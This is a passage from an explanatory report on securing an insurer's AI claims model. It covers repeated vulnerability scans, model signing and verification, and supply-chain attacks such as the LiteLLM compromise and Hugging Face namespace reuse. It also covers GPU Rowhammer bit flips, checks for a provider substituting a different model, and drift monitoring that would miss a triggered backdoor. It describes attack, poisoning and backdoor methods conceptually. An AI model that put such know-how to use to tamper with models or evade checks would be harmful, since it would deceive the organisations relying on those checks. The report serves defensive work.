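A scan that costs $15 to $20 and needs little human work is worth running regularly, even if it is imperfect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying it uses garak for a "highest-priority assessment of models before release". It also gives NVIDIA 0% for open-ended testing by outsiders, because a scanner that checks for known weaknesses can't replace experts looking for new kinds of risk.

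Repeating a scan is most useful after an update, because updates can make a model less secure. In an example from NVIDIA, a version of ChatGPT was much more vulnerable to encoded instructions than an older GPT-3 model, probably because it was better at decoding them. A scan of only the older model would not have shown how vulnerable the newer one was.

The insurer should use the same prompts, settings and judge in every scan, so that it can attribute a change in the score to the model. F5's score for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 91.62 to 89.67 between June and July 2026, but F5 also added an attack to its tests in July, so the model may not have changed.

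Saved attacks need to be run several times, because an attack that worked once doesn't always work again. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks against the model they had originally worked on, 67% of the replays succeeded. A single failed replay after an update is therefore weak evidence that the update fixed the problem. Against the other two models, only 12% of replays succeeded. If the insurer switches to a different model, most of its saved attacks may fail because they were developed against the old one, so it also needs to run new attacks against the replacement.

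## Model signing and checks for tampering

A scan's result applies only to the copy of the model the insurer scanned. If someone later alters that copy or swaps it for another, the insurer may be running a model that nobody has tested. Model signing can detect such a change in the stored files, but not in a computer's memory, and it can't show which model an outside provider is running.

Signing relies on digests, short fingerprints used to recognise approved files. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit digest, and a tiny change to the file produces a completely different digest. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 digest, so matching digests mean the files are the same.

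A digest doesn't show who published the file. Someone who can replace a model on a website can often replace the digest displayed beside it, so the publisher also needs to sign the model.

### How signing and verification work

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) launched version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the file format the tool uses.

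The signing program computes a digest for every file in the model and lists the digests in a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the publisher should have. The signature goes in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. To verify the model, the customer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes every digest and compares the results with the manifest.

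Publishers can lose private keys or have them stolen, so the OpenSSF tool also works with Sigstore, a set of services that removes the need for a permanent key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that links the signature to that account. The certificate expires soon after the publisher signs one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures it didn't authorise.

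Suppose the insurer's claims model has three files: the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The publisher signs a manifest of all three.

| What happens to the model | Does verification catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes one weight | Yes, the digest of the weights file no longer matches |
| Someone deletes the tokenizer | Yes, the manifest lists a file that is missing |
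| Someone adds a fourth file | Yes, unless the insurer has told the software to ignore that file |
| Someone changes a weight and corrects the manifest | Yes, the signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Someone changes a weight and signs a new manifest with their own account | Only if the insurer has specified whose signature it expects |
| Someone puts back an older version that the publisher also signed | No, unless the insurer also checks the version |
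| Someone changes a weight after the check | No, until the next check |

### Who signs and who checks

A few large publishers sign their models. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs every version of its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face, although it still describes signing as experimental in its verification instructions.

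Signing still seems to be rare on Hugging Face as a whole. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked for an older kind of signature, on individual changes to a repository, and found it in only 132 of 63,182 repositories. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) cites research showing that publishers on the platform rarely sign records of where a model came from.

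Websites that host models could sign them on behalf of their users. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, automatically signed each model with the uploader's identity, then verified the signature and displayed the result.

Usually, nobody verifies a model's signature unless the customer runs the command to do so. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that checking signatures when a server downloads a model "remains manual". Kliukovkin contributes to KServe, a widely used system for running models, and has proposed that it check signatures automatically. Under the proposal's strict setting, the server would refuse to start if the signature was missing, because an attacker who controls the storage could delete it. The KServe community was still reviewing the proposal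 in July 2026.

Computing digests during the download adds too little time to justify skipping the check. For a 140-gigabyte model, Kliukovkin found that it added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while computing them afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole model from disk again.

### Bad models and stolen accounts

Signing doesn't help if the model already contained a backdoor when it was signed, and Google (2025) says its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the system that trained the model.

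Attackers who control a publisher's account can also release files in its name. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a gateway package that passes an application's requests to models from different providers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) confirms that two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Integrity360 (2026), a security company, says the attackers used a stolen publishing token. LiteLLM believes the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its automated build process.

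The malicious versions stole passwords and keys for cloud services and servers. According to Trend Micro (2026), people noticed the attack because a bug in the malware kept starting copies of a process until the machine crashed. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, in which researchers discovered the attack at 11:48, more than an hour after the first release.

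LiteLLM is ordinary software, not a model, but an attacker who took over the account that signs a model could do the same. Sigstore's log would help the publisher notice the false signature, though perhaps only after customers had installed the model.

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the whole application, were safe because the image used fixed versions of its components. The insurer can similarly protect itself by recording the digests of the model it tested and rejecting any model that doesn't match them, even a newer version with a valid signature.

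### Abandoned names on Hugging Face

Software usually requests a Hugging Face model by its publisher's name followed by the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deleted its account, anyone could register the publisher's name again. An attacker could then upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and software that still requested the original would download the replacement.

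If a publisher deletes a model, its users will probably notice because their software will stop working. The attack is harder to notice if the publisher transfers the model to another account before closing its own. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so the software keeps working, but the redirection stops once an attacker registers the old name and uploads a model there.

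Saraf and Balassiano, who work for Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both cloud platforms offered Hugging Face models whose publishers no longer existed. The researchers registered one abandoned name for each platform and uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared, and it now blocks those models from being deployed.

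A signature would expose the replacement if the customer's software required one from the original publisher. But that protection depends on how the publisher proves its identity. If a website signs models with the uploader's account name, as in the Kaggle experiment, and lets people reuse abandoned names, the new owner might be able to produce signatures that pass the check. The customer could avoid this problem by checking the digest of the approved model, since the attacker's model would have a different digest.

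### Templates, adapters and compressed copies

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the templates and settings around a model. It notes that publishers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, and that people frequently change templates afterwards. Signing and checking the whole bundle would prevent this attack. Adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change a model's behaviour, pose the same problem. If the insurer adds an unsigned adapter to a signed model, the signature can't show whether the combination is safe.

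A model's original signature also doesn't cover compressed copies, because their bytes are different. People who run models on their own computers typically use a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four. Usually someone other than the original publisher makes this copy. That person can sign it, but their signature doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original.

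An outsider could check a compressed model by compressing the original in the same way and comparing digests. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether this is possible for 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models. None recorded all the information needed to repeat the compression, such as the settings used to build the compression program. These settings can affect how numbers are rounded, so the same weights can produce different files on different computers.

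Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four of the repositories. Using only the information on the models' pages, they couldn't reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried. After they worked out two missing details, seven of eight files matched exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. So the problem is mostly poor record-keeping, much of which publishers could fix. CoSAI, an industry coalition, proposes linking each model's signature to the signatures of the components it depends on.

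### Memory errors on a graphics card

Even if every stored file is correct, the weights can change after the computer loads them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that electric charge leaks from neighbouring rows, turning some of their 0s into 1s or the reverse. The program can do this without permission to write to the neighbouring rows.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated this on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation graphics card that cloud companies also rent out. They attacked five image-recognition models, making up to 50 attempts on each, which took about 30 minutes. In the worst case, changing a single bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The accuracy of the other four also fell below 0.2%.

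One bit can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. The models used 16-bit weights, in which five bits hold an exponent, the power of two that sets the size of the number. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Most other bits matter much less. The researchers tried four bit changes. The two that hit the highest exponent bit ruined the models, and the other two had almost no effect.

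The attacker has to run programs on the same card as the victim and get the victim's data into a vulnerable part of the card's memory. The researchers found only eight vulnerable bits in the parts of the A6000 they tested, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Verifying the stored file would not detect the attack, which changes only the copy in memory. The insurer could periodically recompute a digest of the weights in memory, but the model might give bad answers between checks. A fall in accuracy from 80% to almost zero would soon be obvious even without these checks. The researchers mention earlier work that planted backdoors by changing bits, and those would be much harder to notice.

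The available protection in 2025 was error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so the card can repair a single changed bit. ECC was normally off on these cards because it uses about 6.5% of the memory, and it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%.

ECC is no longer enough to protect against Rowhammer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that causes 500 to 23,500 times as many bit flips as earlier ones, sometimes so close together that ECC can't repair them. With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average and also gave an ordinary program privileges it shouldn't have had. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports takeovers with ECC on for all four cards in the study, but the researchers could turn it on only for the A6000.

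According to OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with IOMMU isolation, which restricts the parts of the main computer's memory that the card can reach. The isolation makes it harder for an attacker to take over the computer, but it wouldn't stop bit changes in the card's own memory. Customers who need more protection can avoid sharing a card with strangers.

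### Checking which model a provider is running

If the insurer uses a model through an outside provider, it has no files to verify. The provider could save money by answering with a smaller or older model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) says a good test should rarely flag an honest provider or miss a substitution, and still work if the provider tries to evade it. A provider might, for example, recognise the test questions and send only those to the promised model.

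#### Comparing the answers statistically

The insurer can send the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the promised model, then compare the answers. Suppose it asks for a random number from 1 to 10, and the promised model picks 7 in 60% of its answers while a cheaper model picks it in 30%. If the provider has switched entirely to the cheaper model, 100 answers will contain about 30 sevens instead of the expected 60, a gap far too large to be chance.

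If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one request in ten, the expected share of sevens is 57%. The insurer would need about 1,700 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this with a 5% risk of accusing an honest provider. An honest provider's settings could also cause a change this small. A higher temperature, for instance, makes a model choose less likely words more often.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to separate these two causes by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the promised model. A change of settings tends to affect all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature. The test used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services running one of two open models. Competing methods that allowed for the same range of settings apparently could not detect 10% substitution from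 200 requests.

#### Recomputing a sample

A customer with the promised model's weights can also check some of the answers by using the same prompt and settings to calculate the probability of each token the provider returned. An answer full of tokens that the promised model would almost never generate is strong evidence that the provider substituted another model.

This works only if the weights are available, so the insurer couldn't do it for Claude or GPT. The insurer also needs to know any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt. It has to allow some disagreement between the answers, because different hardware can round numbers differently, and one different token can change the rest of the answer. A substitute that closely resembles the promised model may stay within that margin.

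*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many verification methods need access that commercial services don't give customers. It also says that tests based only on the style or behaviour of the answers are often easy to defeat with realistic kinds of substitution.

#### Attestation by secure hardware

The provider can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. If the statement includes a digest of the weights, the customer can compare that digest with the promised model's. The comparison could detect even a small change that hardly affects the answers.

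Attestation requires the provider's cooperation, and the customer has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. The attestation must also be tied to each answer, or a provider could attest one server and send the customer's requests to another. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sharif says that no system in commercial use signs each answer in a way that links it to a specific model version.

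### Drift monitoring

Companies often also monitor their models for drift, a change over time in the inputs or results. The insurer might record the average length of claims, the share that mention storms, and the share the model approves. If approvals rise from 62% one week to 71% the next, the monitor raises an alarm.

The alarm doesn't show why approvals rose. A storm may have led to more valid claims, or garages may have started using a new form that the model misreads. The provider may have updated the model, or someone may have tampered with it.

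The insurer can narrow down the cause by verifying the digests of its files and rerunning a fixed set of old claims through the model. If the digests match and the old claims get the same decisions as before, the new claims are the most likely cause.

Drift monitoring can also miss deliberate attacks that affect few cases. If fraudsters used the "blue heron" backdoor in ten claims out of 10,000, the approval rate would rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. The insurer would be unlikely to notice this among ordinary weekly changes.
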